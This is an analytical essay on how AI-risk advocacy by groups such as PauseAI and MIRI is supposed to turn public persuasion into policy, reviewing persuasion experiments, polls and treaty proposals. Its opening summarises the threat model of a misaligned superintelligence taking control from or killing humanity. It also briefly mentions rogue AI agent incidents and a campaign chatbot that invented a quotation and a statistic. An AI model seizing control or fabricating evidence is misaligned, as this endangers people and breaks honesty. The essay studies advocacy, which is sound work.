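# How AI safety communication is meant to change policy: from informing audiences to public opinion and protest

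## What is supposed to happen between hearing about AI risk and a change in policy?

AI safety communication means telling people outside the field that advanced AI could be dangerous and asking them to do something about it. For years the discussion stayed mostly among researchers and on a few internet forums. The success of ChatGPT in 2023 brought it to a much wider audience, and campaigners have since published books, promoted films, briefed legislators and marched past the offices of AI companies. Most of them want governments to slow or stop the most dangerous AI development. They can't impose this themselves, so they try to change what other people think and hope this will lead to a change in policy.

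The basic case for concern about AI begins with the fact that engineers train modern AI systems rather than write them rule by rule. Training produces an enormous set of numbers. Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, told the US Senate in a written statement that anyone who looks inside such a system finds only trillions of these numbers, which somehow produce its output. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a system's aims match those of its makers, which researchers call the alignment problem. Yet the leading companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every kind of thinking, and each fears that a rival will build it first. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could permanently take control from people, or kill them. Bourgon called human extinction the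 most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before solving alignment. Other leading experts put the chance nearer 10%, a figure cited by MIRI's governance researchers in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). "Catastrophic risk from AI" means the risk that advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes control.

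Whether that case is right is a separate question from whether telling people about it changes policy, because policymakers can ignore a true warning or pass laws in response to a false one.

A theory of change explains, step by step, how an activity is supposed to lead to a desired result. Many campaigners want a pause, meaning a law or treaty that halts the training of AI systems more powerful than a set limit. Some take the mass route, working through public opinion, votes and protest. Others take the insider route and try to persuade legislators, officials or company staff directly. Both routes depend on salience, which is how much weight people give an issue relative to others, as distinct from their opinion about it. For example, a voter who believes that AI might end humanity can still choose a candidate based on food prices.

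### The steps, and where each route enters

Written out in full, the mass route has eight steps.

1. Exposure: a person meets the argument in a film, an interview, a news story or a conversation.
2. Understanding: the person follows it well enough to know that it concerns future systems escaping control, rather than chatbots that make mistakes.
3. Belief: the person accepts that the danger is real.
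4. Priority: the person gives it enough weight, against rent and health care and everything else, to vote or act on it.
5. Participation: the person does something observable for the cause, such as writing to a legislator, joining a group or attending a protest.
6. Political pressure: enough people do this, visibly enough, that officials see a cost in ignoring them.
7. Law: a legislature passes a statute, or governments conclude a treaty.
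8. A real reduction in risk: developers comply, nobody escapes the rules by moving abroad, and the rules cover the systems that matter.

A person who agrees with the movement's aims is a sympathiser, whether or not they ever reach participation.

On the insider route, a legislator still has to hear the argument, understand it, believe it and give it priority. The campaigner needs to persuade hundreds of such people rather than millions, and hopes their conviction will lead directly to law, without mass participation or pressure from voters. Persuading a company can make even a law unnecessary. PauseAI, an international protest and lobbying group, includes a plan of this kind in its public strategy page, *Theory of Change*. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used for AI training, TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from ASML, so a halt at any one of the three would halt the industry.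 PauseAI proposes to lobby those firms and the governments with leverage over them.

The two routes assume different things about what a convinced legislator will do. In its communications strategy, MIRI (2024) argued that policymakers will pass strong enough laws "if and only if" they understand that misaligned superhuman AI would kill everyone, including their own children. Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes of PauseAI disagree. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, an essay from mid-2026, they imagine a member of the European Parliament who receives an excellent briefing, more or less believes it, and does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting and no constituent has written to her about it. Their one real example is Saskia Bricmont, a member of that parliament, who told them at a conference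 in Brussels that she agreed but needed more public support. This is weak evidence, since a politician who would rather not act has an incentive to say that she lacks public support. Da Rui and Fournes also concede that governments reached earlier moratoria, such as the one on human cloning, without a strong constituency behind them, but they answer that companies and states have far stronger incentives to press on with AI.

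### What the organisations say they are doing

PauseAI began in 2023, when Joep Meindertsma opened a chat server for people who wanted a halt to AI development. It is now a federation of national groups in more than fifteen countries; PauseAI US is a separate body. According to PauseAI's strategy page, there are already worried experts and public support for slowing AI down. It sees the obstacles as the race between companies and between countries, a widespread failure to see how fast AI is improving, and the difficulty of grasping a danger this large. Its members work to grow the movement, protest, lobby as volunteers and inform the public. The protests are partly meant to recruit new members. In its *Communication Strategy*, PauseAI tells volunteers to lean on the authority of well-known scientists, because a listener's first impulse is to dismiss the scenario as crazy. It also tells them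 to speak plainly and show their feelings.

PauseAI's accounts do not quite agree on what prevents policy change. According to its strategy page, the core problem in politics is a lack of information and emotional grasp. Da Rui and Fournes say the argument was fine but the incentive was missing. More briefings would help if politicians lack information, but would do little if they lack an incentive.

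Their essay also replaces the single line of steps with five conditions that must hold together before a pause is possible:

- a public mandate visible enough to reward leaders who sign;
- a consensus among elites that pausing is responsible;
- political will in several major powers;
- a technical and legal framework ready for use;
- the capacity to turn a triggering event into political action.

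PauseAI claims to work mainly on the mandate, the political will and the capacity to respond, and leaves elite opinion and technical design mostly to experts and policy organisations.

Much of the argument for funding the group now rests on the last condition. Da Rui and Fournes expect that the decisive opening will almost certainly follow some event, which can also bring a sudden surge of participation that the writers Mark and Paul Engler call "the moment of the whirlwind". They argue that the group must build its organising capacity beforehand, because the opening will last only a few weeks, which is too short to find and train local leaders. To build that capacity, they have each organiser train the next ones. PauseAI has tried its rapid-response system once, when Anthropic's model Claude Mythos came out, and numerous volunteers said that the broadcast helped them explain the news to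 others. The trial showed that PauseAI can reach its own members quickly, but nobody has yet tested whether it can use a surge of participation to get laws passed.

PauseAI UK, the British chapter, sees its role more narrowly. It leaves mass persuasion to other organisations and expects AI progress itself to cause most of the public alarm. It aims to turn diffuse public concern into focused political pressure and sustain that pressure long enough to have an effect. It has sketched two ways of succeeding. In one, 10,000 dedicated volunteers lobby every member of Parliament as persistently as a trade association would. In the other, a serious but survivable AI disaster brings a million people to a march in Westminster.

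MIRI came to public communication from technical research. Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded it in 2000 to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, but he soon concluded that such AI would be hard to align, and MIRI spent most of the next two decades on the technical problem of aligning it. Its leaders grew pessimistic around 2020 and shifted much of the work to public communication in 2023. Its 2024 strategy put policymakers and their staff first, then the advisers they trust, then the general public, because elected officials want to please constituents. MIRI chose blunt language because its staff feared that ordinary political bargaining would reduce any law to an ineffective compromise, and they thought other groups were already making the case diplomatically. They declined to invest in protests, which they said did not suit their strengths.

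In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book argues that any superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and they hoped it would rally both decision-makers and ordinary readers. It reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list, and interviews with them drew millions of views. MIRI (2025) wrote afterwards that "the end goal is not media coverage". It reported that several members of the US Congress had told its staff the book affected their thinking, but said it was not yet clear how far this would lead to action. Of the steps towards policy change, MIRI could therefore show wide exposure and some reports of belief, though those reports all came from its own conversations.

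By mid-2026 MIRI was also encouraging readers to take political action. Its newsletter *Announcing* (2026) advertised a march in San Francisco and asked readers to press their representatives for an international halt. The newsletter introduced AI StopWatch, a daily news channel that covers jobs, robots and privacy as well as extinction. The staff hoped that people who came for the nearer issues would take an interest in extinction too.

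MIRI has also set out what the law should contain. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its governance team compared four possible futures and judged that only a halt, with the means to enforce it, avoided an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. The team published a draft treaty in November 2025 and a shorter account, MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the following May. The draft has fifteen articles and would start as an agreement between the United States and China, which other countries would join. It sets limits by the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Above 10²² operations, developers would have to report the run and inspectors from both countries would have to approve it. Above 10²⁴, the treaty would forbid training altogether, and further training of an existing model would have to stay below 10²³. The 10²⁴ ceiling is less than a tenth of the training compute for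 GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and which took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The treaty controls hardware because software is hard to monitor. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth roughly $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility. The draft restricts research that would make training cheaper or more powerful, allows inspections at short notice, and permits sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military action against anyone building superintelligence. MIRI does not expect governments to sign this immediately. It proposes that they first jointly promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, then set up secure channels and give advance notice of large training runs, and only then accept binding limits. In the version published in conference proceedings, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) judge the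 design technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but say the political will does not exist. MIRI replies that political will often looks absent until it suddenly appears after a crisis, a surge of public support or a change of mind among policymakers. The treaty therefore covers the last two steps in detail but depends on others to achieve the earlier ones.

### The arithmetic

Suppose that N people see a message. Let u be the share of them who understand it, b the share of those who believe it, s the share of believers who make it a priority, and p the share of those who then participate. The number of active participants, A, is

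A = N × u × b × s × p

Each share is a conditional probability, calculated only among people who passed the previous step. The following example uses invented numbers for a film with a million viewers.

| Step | Share who pass (invented) | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | | 1,000,000 |
| Understanding | 40% | 400,000 |
| Belief | 50% | 200,000 |
| Priority | 5% | 10,000 |
| Participation | 2% | 200 |

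None of these shares is absurdly low, but together they reduce a million viewers to 200 active people. Some of the 200 would have been active without the film, so the film's real effect is smaller.

Doubling any factor in the formula doubles the result, whatever the factor's starting size. Raising participation from 2% to 4% gives 400, and so does raising understanding from 40% to 80% or doubling the audience. The formula therefore gives no reason to favor participation, even though 98 of every 100 people drop out at that step.

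Targeting a small factor does have two advantages. First, it has more room to grow. Belief, at 50%, can at most double, while participation, at 2%, could in principle rise fiftyfold. Second, each percentage point matters more when the share is small. Adding one point to participation brings the total to 300, while adding one to understanding brings it to only 205. But the campaigner needs to know how far a given sum of money or month of work would move each factor, and the formula doesn't show that. If a month's work would double the audience but raise participation only from 2% to 2.2%, it would be better spent on the audience.

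The last steps need a different calculation, because a law either passes or doesn't. The expected reduction in risk is the chance that A participants create enough pressure, times the chance of a law given that pressure, times the amount by which the law cuts the risk. Doubling the number of letters may not double the first chance, since 400 letters spread over a whole country may go as unnoticed as 200. Stricter laws are also less likely to pass. To use invented numbers again, a treaty with a 10% chance of adoption that would halve the risk gives the same expected reduction as a mild statute with a 50% chance that would cut the risk by a tenth. By refusing to compromise, MIRI is in effect betting that mild statutes cut the risk by almost nothing.

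"The weakest step" can therefore mean the step with the largest loss, which in the example is participation. It can also mean the step where added effort gains least, which could be a step with a high pass rate that no campaign can raise further. Or it can mean the step with the least evidence, where nobody knows the pass rate. The organisations' own records contain little evidence on pass rates. PauseAI could not count participation until 2026, when it ran its first campaign with an email tool called Activoice. MIRI said in 2024 that it found its media channels hard to compare, and at the end of 2025 it still needed to hire someone to measure which arguments work.

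Simply multiplying the steps together also misleads, because the steps affect each other. Protests bring press coverage, which exposes more people to the message. Da Rui and Fournes think that many people keep their worry to themselves because they assume it is unpopular, so each person who speaks up makes it easier for the next. Participation can also come before belief. They report that people who joined a London march in February 2026 over the present harms of AI came to support a pause at the assembly afterwards, though this depends on the organisers' account being correct.

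Events matter even more, because they change several factors at once. Suppose that in one year out of ten an AI disaster makes both priority and participation four times as high as in the example. The film then yields 3,200 active people in the bad year and 200 in each of the others, an average of 500. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying would give only 338. In this invented case, nearly two thirds of the participants come from the single year with a disaster, which is the best argument for PauseAI's insistence on being ready beforehand. MIRI's staff seem to think that such a moment may have come. In autumn 2026, after a series of incidents with rogue AI agents and calls from the heads of AI companies for a slowdown, a post on MIRI's website opened with the announcement that the global conversation on AI had begun.

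Participation also depends on how many people are already taking part. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better*, a forum essay, describes a simple model in which each person joins a protest only after seeing enough others do so. Suppose 50 people will march regardless, 100 more will join once they have seen 50, and 1,000 more once they have seen 150. The marches grow to 1,150. If the middle group needs to see 60 people instead of 50, the marches stay at 50, even though public opinion is almost the same in both cases. The essay concludes that campaigners should inform the public first and protest later, because a small march may introduce people to AI risk as the concern of a "crazy fringe". Commenters disagreed about this. One answered that small protests are the only way to get large ones. Another recalled campaigns over internet freedom and over a railway station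 in his home town that were big almost from the start, and a third pointed out that the station's opponents could draw on a long tradition of environmental protest in southern Germany.

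## Does hearing the case change what people believe?

In the invented example of a film with a million viewers, half of those who understood the argument believed it. Some of them would have believed it without seeing the film, and a poll of people leaving the cinema can't identify them. Measuring the film's effect requires comparing viewers' answers with their own answers from before the film or, better, with those of similar people who never saw it.

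### The information-deficit model

Campaigners who expect the argument itself to be mainly what persuades people are relying on what researchers call the information-deficit model. It holds that the public disagrees with experts because it lacks facts, so supplying the facts will end the disagreement. Noah Wilson, who advocates more public outreach on AI, holds almost exactly this view. After many conversations with friends and relatives, Wilson concluded in *Effective AI Outreach* that sceptics simply don't understand what the risks are, rather than rejecting them. PauseAI assumes much the same about politicians on its strategy page.

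Researchers of science communication began to doubt the model in the early 1990s. The sociologist Brian Wynne studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, whose land had taken fallout from the Chernobyl disaster. Officials expected to lift restrictions on selling sheep within weeks but kept them for years. Their scientists also ignored what the farmers knew about grazing on the hills. The farmers stopped trusting the scientists, and more facts from them would hardly have helped. Dan Kahan and colleagues reported a different problem in 2012, after surveying about 1,500 American adults on climate change. The people who knew the most science were the most sharply divided, along cultural lines, when they should have agreed if ignorance caused the disagreement.

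It isn't obvious whether knowing more about AI should make people more or less concerned about it. *Beyond the machine*, a 2026 article on public trust, cites research in which citizens who felt better informed about AI were more willing to see it used. But feeling informed may only mean being used to chatbots, which has little to do with the alignment problem. Among the AI experts surveyed in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), by contrast, those least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Worried people have more reason to read about safety, though, so the correlation doesn't show that reading causes worry. When experts in the same survey were given safety articles to read, their concern rose slightly, but too little to establish an effect.

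Some evidence does support the model. The psychologist Thomas Costello and his colleagues had 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot instructed to talk them out of it. The chatbot responded to each person's own reasons. Belief fell by 20% on average and stayed down for at least two months, according to Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs*. One interpretation, given in the Los Angeles Times' *AI can rescue people from conspiracy theory rabbit holes* (2024), is that facts do persuade, and people usually fail to change someone's mind because they can't come up with the right facts for that person.

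A follow-up experiment, *Just the Facts* (2026), tested what made such conversations work by giving the chatbot different instructions. The chatbot was much less persuasive when it couldn't use evidence or reasoned counterargument. Other changes mattered little. When told to be brief, it wrote about half as many words and still cut belief by about 14 points. When it told people that it would try to persuade them, belief still fell by about 9 points.

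Lack of facts is one of several causes of disagreement, and a persuader who knows which facts a particular listener is missing can supply them. It is less clear how far this applies to AI risk. A claim about how a building collapsed can be checked against records, but the case for catastrophic risk from AI is a forecast about systems that don't exist yet, and well-informed people dispute it.

### Before and after a talk at Harvard

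The most direct test of the case took place on March 11, 2026, at a public book event at Harvard. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections collected from colleagues and people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human writing and so might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

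Attendees answered an anonymous survey on their phones before and after. It asked them to choose one of seven ranges for how likely future AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. Of roughly 180 people in the room, 129 completed the first survey and 113 the second, and the organisers could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

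Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reported that the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from only seven ranges, so a few of them crossing a boundary can move the median from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 chose the same range both times, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

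People who knew less about the subject moved more:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Mean shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

(One person had heard nothing about it.) The groups had started from similar estimates, so the difference between them arose during the evening. The experts' decline is based on two people and could easily be chance. The newcomers' rise is harder to dismiss as chance, and the deficit model would predict it.

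The share of survey respondents who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93% to 96%, and the share who strongly agreed rose from 73% to 85%. Average confidence in the risk estimates also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, with the largest increase among newcomers.

This audience was unusual. In a 2023 poll, 70% of American voters agreed with the same statement about global priority, while in a 2024 survey only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did. People who spend an evening at a talk with that title are probably more willing than most to hear the speaker out, though those who already agree have less scope to increase their agreement. The people who completed both surveys were also self-selected. If the other 90 or so people in the room didn't change their views at all, the average rise across the whole audience was about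 3 points.

The lack of a control group is more serious. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if people tended to raise their estimates than if they were equally likely to raise or lower them. That makes chance a poor explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of the argument from the effect of everything else that happened between the two surveys. People had just spent an hour among others who took extinction seriously, and they knew which answer the speaker hoped for. Anonymity reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Kestin and Soares take the link between rising estimates and rising confidence as a sign that people updated their beliefs, but a person influenced by a sympathetic audience would also feel more sure. A randomly chosen half of the audience could have filled in the second survey after an hour's talk on another subject, and the difference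 between the halves would have been the effect of the case for AI risk.

The people who ran the study also took part in the event it measured. Soares wrote the book, gave the talk and leads an organisation that wants people to accept the book's conclusion, and his co-author on the study chaired the conversation. They disclose both roles in the paper, list many of its limits, and took most of the survey wording from other people's questionnaires. There is no sign that anyone manipulated the figures. Still, they had a stake in the answer, and they chose the event, the questions and when to measure. They measured at the end of the evening, when any effect should be near its peak.

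### Arguments read by strangers

In 2024, Katja Grace and Nathan Young of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tested arguments about AI risk without a speaker or a self-selected audience. They surveyed about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the largest. Each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause humanity to go extinct or lose much of its power, read one short argument, rated it, and estimated the chance again. One of the arguments, set out in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, was the familiar one about capable AI systems with the wrong aims.

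In the large round, 20% of people raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% left it alone. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports that the average rose by "about 1.3%", but doesn't specify whether this means percentage points. The average estimate across the survey was 24%, so a rise of 1.3 points would bring it to about 25.3%, and a relative rise of 1.3% to about 24.3%. The effect is small either way, and it may be due to chance. About 100 of the 500 people raised their estimate and 75 lowered it, and a gap at least that wide would occur roughly one time in fifteen if the arguments had no effect.

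The survey included a rough control. Some participants read the same introduction as the others, which said that an argument that AI might threaten humanity would follow, but the argument they then read was only that AI might contribute a good deal to making music. It did poorly at raising estimates of the danger, but two of the genuine arguments did worse. Participants also rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. One reader of the post reasonably objected that it is a perfectly compelling argument about music. How compelling people found an argument is therefore weak evidence of whether it changed their view of the danger.

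In the first round, which listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 didn't change them. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about once in eighty times. Estimates rose overall in later rounds that left the counterarguments out. The counterarguments probably caused the difference, but this isn't proven, because Grace and Young compared separate rounds and didn't randomly assign people within one. Nobody answered the objections in that survey, as Soares could at Harvard. A reader suggested adding a reply to each, which might cancel their effect.

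This is the most worrying of these results for a campaign, though it is small. Someone who sees a film may read a dismissive column the next day, with nobody there to reply. A test in which people read only one side probably overstates the effect the same message would have in a public debate.

The figures are also fragile because much of a measured shift in belief can come from the form of the question. People moved more often, in both directions, when they answered with a slider, since it is hard to hit the same number twice. They gave much lower estimates when they chose from buttons, perhaps because buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers seem reasonable. An appeal to expert opinion did worst of all, although PauseAI tells its volunteers to rely on the authority of scientists. But the text gave 5% as an example of experts' estimates of the chance of extinction, and a reader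 commenting on *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* pointed out that anyone who had started above 5% would come down. Grace accurately called the exercise a "small and scrappy poll".

### Asking people whether they have changed their minds

Wilson's results look far more encouraging. He had 100 Americans each read one of four short texts on AI risk and answer two questions, which took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who said "much more", and about 80% said they had become more supportive of federal regulation. Differences between the four texts were too small to distinguish from chance. Wilson took the results as confirmation that public concern is easy to influence.

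But he only asked people, after they had read the text, whether it had affected their concern, and never measured the concern itself. To answer accurately, a reader has to remember how worried they were three minutes earlier, compare this with how worried they are now, and work out what caused any difference. Most people will instead report whether the text seemed worrying. A person who was already very concerned may well tick "much more concerned" to say that they agree.

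The answer options also biased the result toward more concern. Three of the five were degrees of more concern, one was "no change" and one was "less concerned", so someone clicking at random would report more concern three times in five. Twenty of the participants were Wilson's friends and family, who presumably knew what he hoped to find, and he recruited the other 80 through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. He had no comparison group that read about something else.

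Measuring a change in belief requires asking people the same neutral question twice, or comparing people who got the message with people who did not. People can find an argument compelling and still move away from its conclusion. One person in the AI Impacts survey rated an argument four out of five for being compelling, then cut their estimate of doom from 26% to zero. Only a fifth of people in that survey's large round raised their estimates after three minutes, compared with a third of the people at Harvard after an hour. Wilson's 79% is best read as the share of people who found his texts alarming.

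The same problem affects a chatbot that campaigners built to argue the case for AI risk to one person at a time. Its makers asked users to score its replies on a scale that ended in "completely changed my mind". In *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, the developer was optimistic about the scores but admitted that people who rate replies may not be typical. Some of the positive scores came from AI safety researchers, who presumably already accepted most of the case. A critic also caught the chatbot inventing a quotation and a statistic from a real survey. The developer answered that this was rare and that most conversations dealt with the arguments themselves. Even rare false citations can do more damage to a campaign that relies on being right than to most other campaigns.

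### What randomised experiments find

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three randomized experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. The other studies lack this kind of test. Participants were assigned at random to read five headlines with opening lines about AI as an existential threat, about its present harms or about its benefits, or to a control group that read none. Because the groups were alike apart from the headlines, any difference in their later answers beyond chance must come from what they read.

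Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, found that headlines about existential risk from AI raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause catastrophe by 0.28 points in one experiment and 0.25 in another, on a scale from 1 to 5. That is about a fifteenth of the scale's range. On a scale from 1 to 10, the rise was 0.31 points, which could have been chance after a correction for the many hypotheses tested. Participants still rated present harms such as bias and misinformation as more likely than extinction.

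This is decent evidence that news about extinction moves belief a little in the intended direction, at least in 2024 and for a few minutes. But participants saw only five headlines, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times*. That is far less than they would get from an hour with Soares or a 27-minute film. A person can also rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe without thinking it will.

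Research on other political subjects suggests what a fuller message might achieve. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults either read a persuasive message from an AI model or had a conversation with it, which lasted nine minutes on average. Conversation moved opinion by 2.9 percentage points more than the static message with one model (41% more) and 3.6 points more with another (52% more), so the message alone must have moved people by about 7 points and the conversation by about 10. But Petrova (2026), in *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion*, describes research in which conversations and heavily customised messages did no better than a single basic argument. Campaigners therefore can't yet assume that dialogue is worth the extra effort, although using a chatbot keeps that effort low.

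Film doesn't seem to be especially persuasive either. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two large experiments in which people were more likely to believe an event had happened when they saw it on video than when they read about it. But video changed their political attitudes only slightly more than text did. A film about AI may still be the better investment if many more people would watch it than would read an equivalent essay.

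*Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers told some of 993 parents that unrestricted use of AI tools could erode children's quantitative skills in the long run. These parents came to expect harm, while the control group still expected a benefit, a difference of 0.43 standard deviations. The informed parents' demand for AI tools for their own children barely changed, but they became more supportive of restrictions that would apply to everyone. That could help people who want laws such as a pause, because voters can support a common rule without giving up ChatGPT. The shift may not be as large for warnings about extinction, which is much harder for parents to picture than a child who no longer learns arithmetic.

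### How a shift fades

Most of these studies measured belief within minutes, but a campaign needs the change to last until someone votes or writes a letter. The evidence on how long such changes last comes from studies of other topics and is mixed. Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby (2018) randomly assigned members of the public and policy professionals to read newspaper opinion pieces on American policy questions. Readers moved towards the writer's position by about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effect shrank in the following days, but the researchers could still detect it a month later.

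Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) found less persuasion in election campaigns. They combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact, such as visits, calls and mail, with nine new ones they ran themselves. Their best estimate of the average effect on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. When campaigns contacted people long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, they sometimes found persuasion, but it later faded.

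The difference probably comes from what people already knew and believed. Voters in a general election know the candidates' parties and hear from both sides until the last day, whereas many readers of an opinion piece on transport spending have no firm view. AI risk seems more like transport spending for now, and the large shifts among newcomers at Harvard are consistent with this. It would become more like an election if the political parties took opposite sides on it.

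How long a shift lasts depends on the shape of its decline as well as the speed. Suppose a talk raises the audience's average estimate by 6 points, and a survey ten days later finds 3 points left. One possibility is that the whole effect halves every ten days. After t days the remaining shift is then

S(t) = 6 × 2^(−t/10)

Another is that 4 of the 6 points came from the mood of the evening and halve every five days, while 2 points came from something people learned and kept:

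S(t) = 2 + 4 × 2^(−t/5)

| Days after the talk | Everything fades | Part of it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 30 | 0.8 | 2.1 |
| 60 | 0.1 | 2.0 |

Although these numbers are invented, they illustrate a real difficulty. A single follow-up after ten days can't distinguish an effect that fades completely from one that partly lasts, even though by the second month only the lasting one has achieved anything. The two also respond differently to repetition. If the whole effect fades, a monthly talk to the same people never raises it much above 6 points, and it falls below 1 point just before each new talk. If part of it lasts and each talk adds something new, the gains can build up. The effects of the opinion pieces and the conversations with conspiracy believers seem closer to the lasting kind, while those of campaign contact seem to fade. Asking the Harvard audience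 again after two months would have taken little effort and been more informative than having a bigger audience on the night.

### What a changed mind costs

Most cost estimates for AI risk communication measure only how much attention it gets. In *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (2025), Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to compare YouTube channels about AI safety the way the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health programmes. They multiplied views by video length and by the share of each video that people watch, then weighted the result by how influential the audience is, how well the video conveys its message, and how closely that message matches what the donor wants to spread. By their estimate, good channels produce 150 to 300 of these adjusted minutes per dollar. Paying YouTube to promote an existing video buys about 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar.

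The result of that comparison depends heavily on the weights, which Abramovitch says are subjective. The raw data were also unreliable. One creator replied that with correct viewing figures and costs, his short clips scored 389 rather than the published 18, and that people watched 12% of the length of his most viewed podcasts, not the 33% the estimate had assumed. Abramovitch accepted that some of the data were wrong but stood by his cost figures, because he had counted the value of unpaid time for everyone.

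The cost of a lasting change in belief is the cost of reaching one person, divided by the share of people the message moves beyond any change in a control group, and divided again by the fraction of that change that lasts. For example, a 15-minute video might cost 15 cents per viewer. If it moves 5% of viewers (the share who went up minus the share who went down in the large AI Impacts round) and a third of the change lasts, each lasting change costs $9. If it moves only 1%, each costs $45, and if the true effect is zero, no budget is large enough. Persuasion looks much cheaper when measured by self-reports. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 readers, or about $2 for each person who said they were more concerned.

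Estimates from political campaigning are higher. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers randomly assigned Americans to talk to a chatbot about a subject such as the minimum wage, watch a persuasive video of a real person on the subject, or watch an unrelated video. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and about $100 with ordinary campaign methods, including the cost of getting people's attention. At $50 per person, persuading one million Americans about AI risk would cost $50 million, not counting any further cost of getting them to act, such as by writing letters.

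Averages of this kind don't show whether viewers go on to act, which campaigners care about. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* argues that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if the aim is to make people act. Abramovitch had himself found an example when he asked about 50 people which AI safety creators they watched. Everyone named Robert Miles first, although his view counts are not especially high, and three said they worked in AI safety because of his videos.

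## Do people who worry about AI treat it as a priority?

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 American adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. Democrats were more likely than Republicans to call the pace too fast, by 76% to 54%. About eight in ten adults, with similar shares in both parties, wanted the government to give priority to keeping AI under human control.

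The same autumn, ABC News, the *Washington Post* and Ipsos polled 2,545 American adults, and 57% said AI was bad for society. In the same poll, 33% saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction, compared with 73% for hacking and 65% for job losses.

These figures measure opinion rather than how much the issue matters to people. People can also hear a lot about an issue without treating it as a priority. In a June poll by the consultancy Narrative Strategies (2026), 48% of registered voters said they had recently seen, read or heard "a lot" about AI, compared with 36% for healthcare costs. Yet voters consistently give healthcare more weight than AI.

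### Three ways to ask what matters

Pollsters measure salience in three main ways. They can ask an open question, which people answer by naming an issue in their own words. They can ask people to choose one or a few issues from a list. Or they can ask people to rate the importance of each issue separately, which lets people call every issue very important.

The three ways of asking can give very different results even if everyone answers honestly. Suppose 100 voters score issues out of ten. All of them give food prices a 9, while 50 give AI a 7 and the rest give it a 3. If 7 counts as "very important", half the voters rate AI as very important. If they have to name a single issue, nobody names AI, because all 100 scored food prices higher. If they choose three issues from a list, AI's share depends on what else is on the list.

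Each month Gallup (2026) asks Americans an open question about the most important problem facing the country. In July, 28% named an economic problem, 28% the government or poor leadership, and 12% immigration. The category that would include most answers about AI, "advancement of computers/technology", reached 1% in April. In every other month from January to July it stayed below 0.5%, which is fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200. People could give more than one answer, and the July answers added up to 133%, so few can have named AI even as a second choice.

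Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under other categories, such as fear of losing work to AI under unemployment and anger about electricity bills under the cost of living. The July interviews also ended on the 19th, just as news of that month's incidents with rogue AI agents was coming out, so the share may have risen since. But Pew Research Center (2026) got a similar result in early July, when it asked registered voters an open question about which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress discuss. The cost of living came first with 15%, and fewer than 4% named AI.

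Voters can care about an issue even if few of them name it in response to an open question. In July, only 4% of Gallup's respondents named healthcare and 3% named war in the Middle East, although the United States had been fighting Iran since February.

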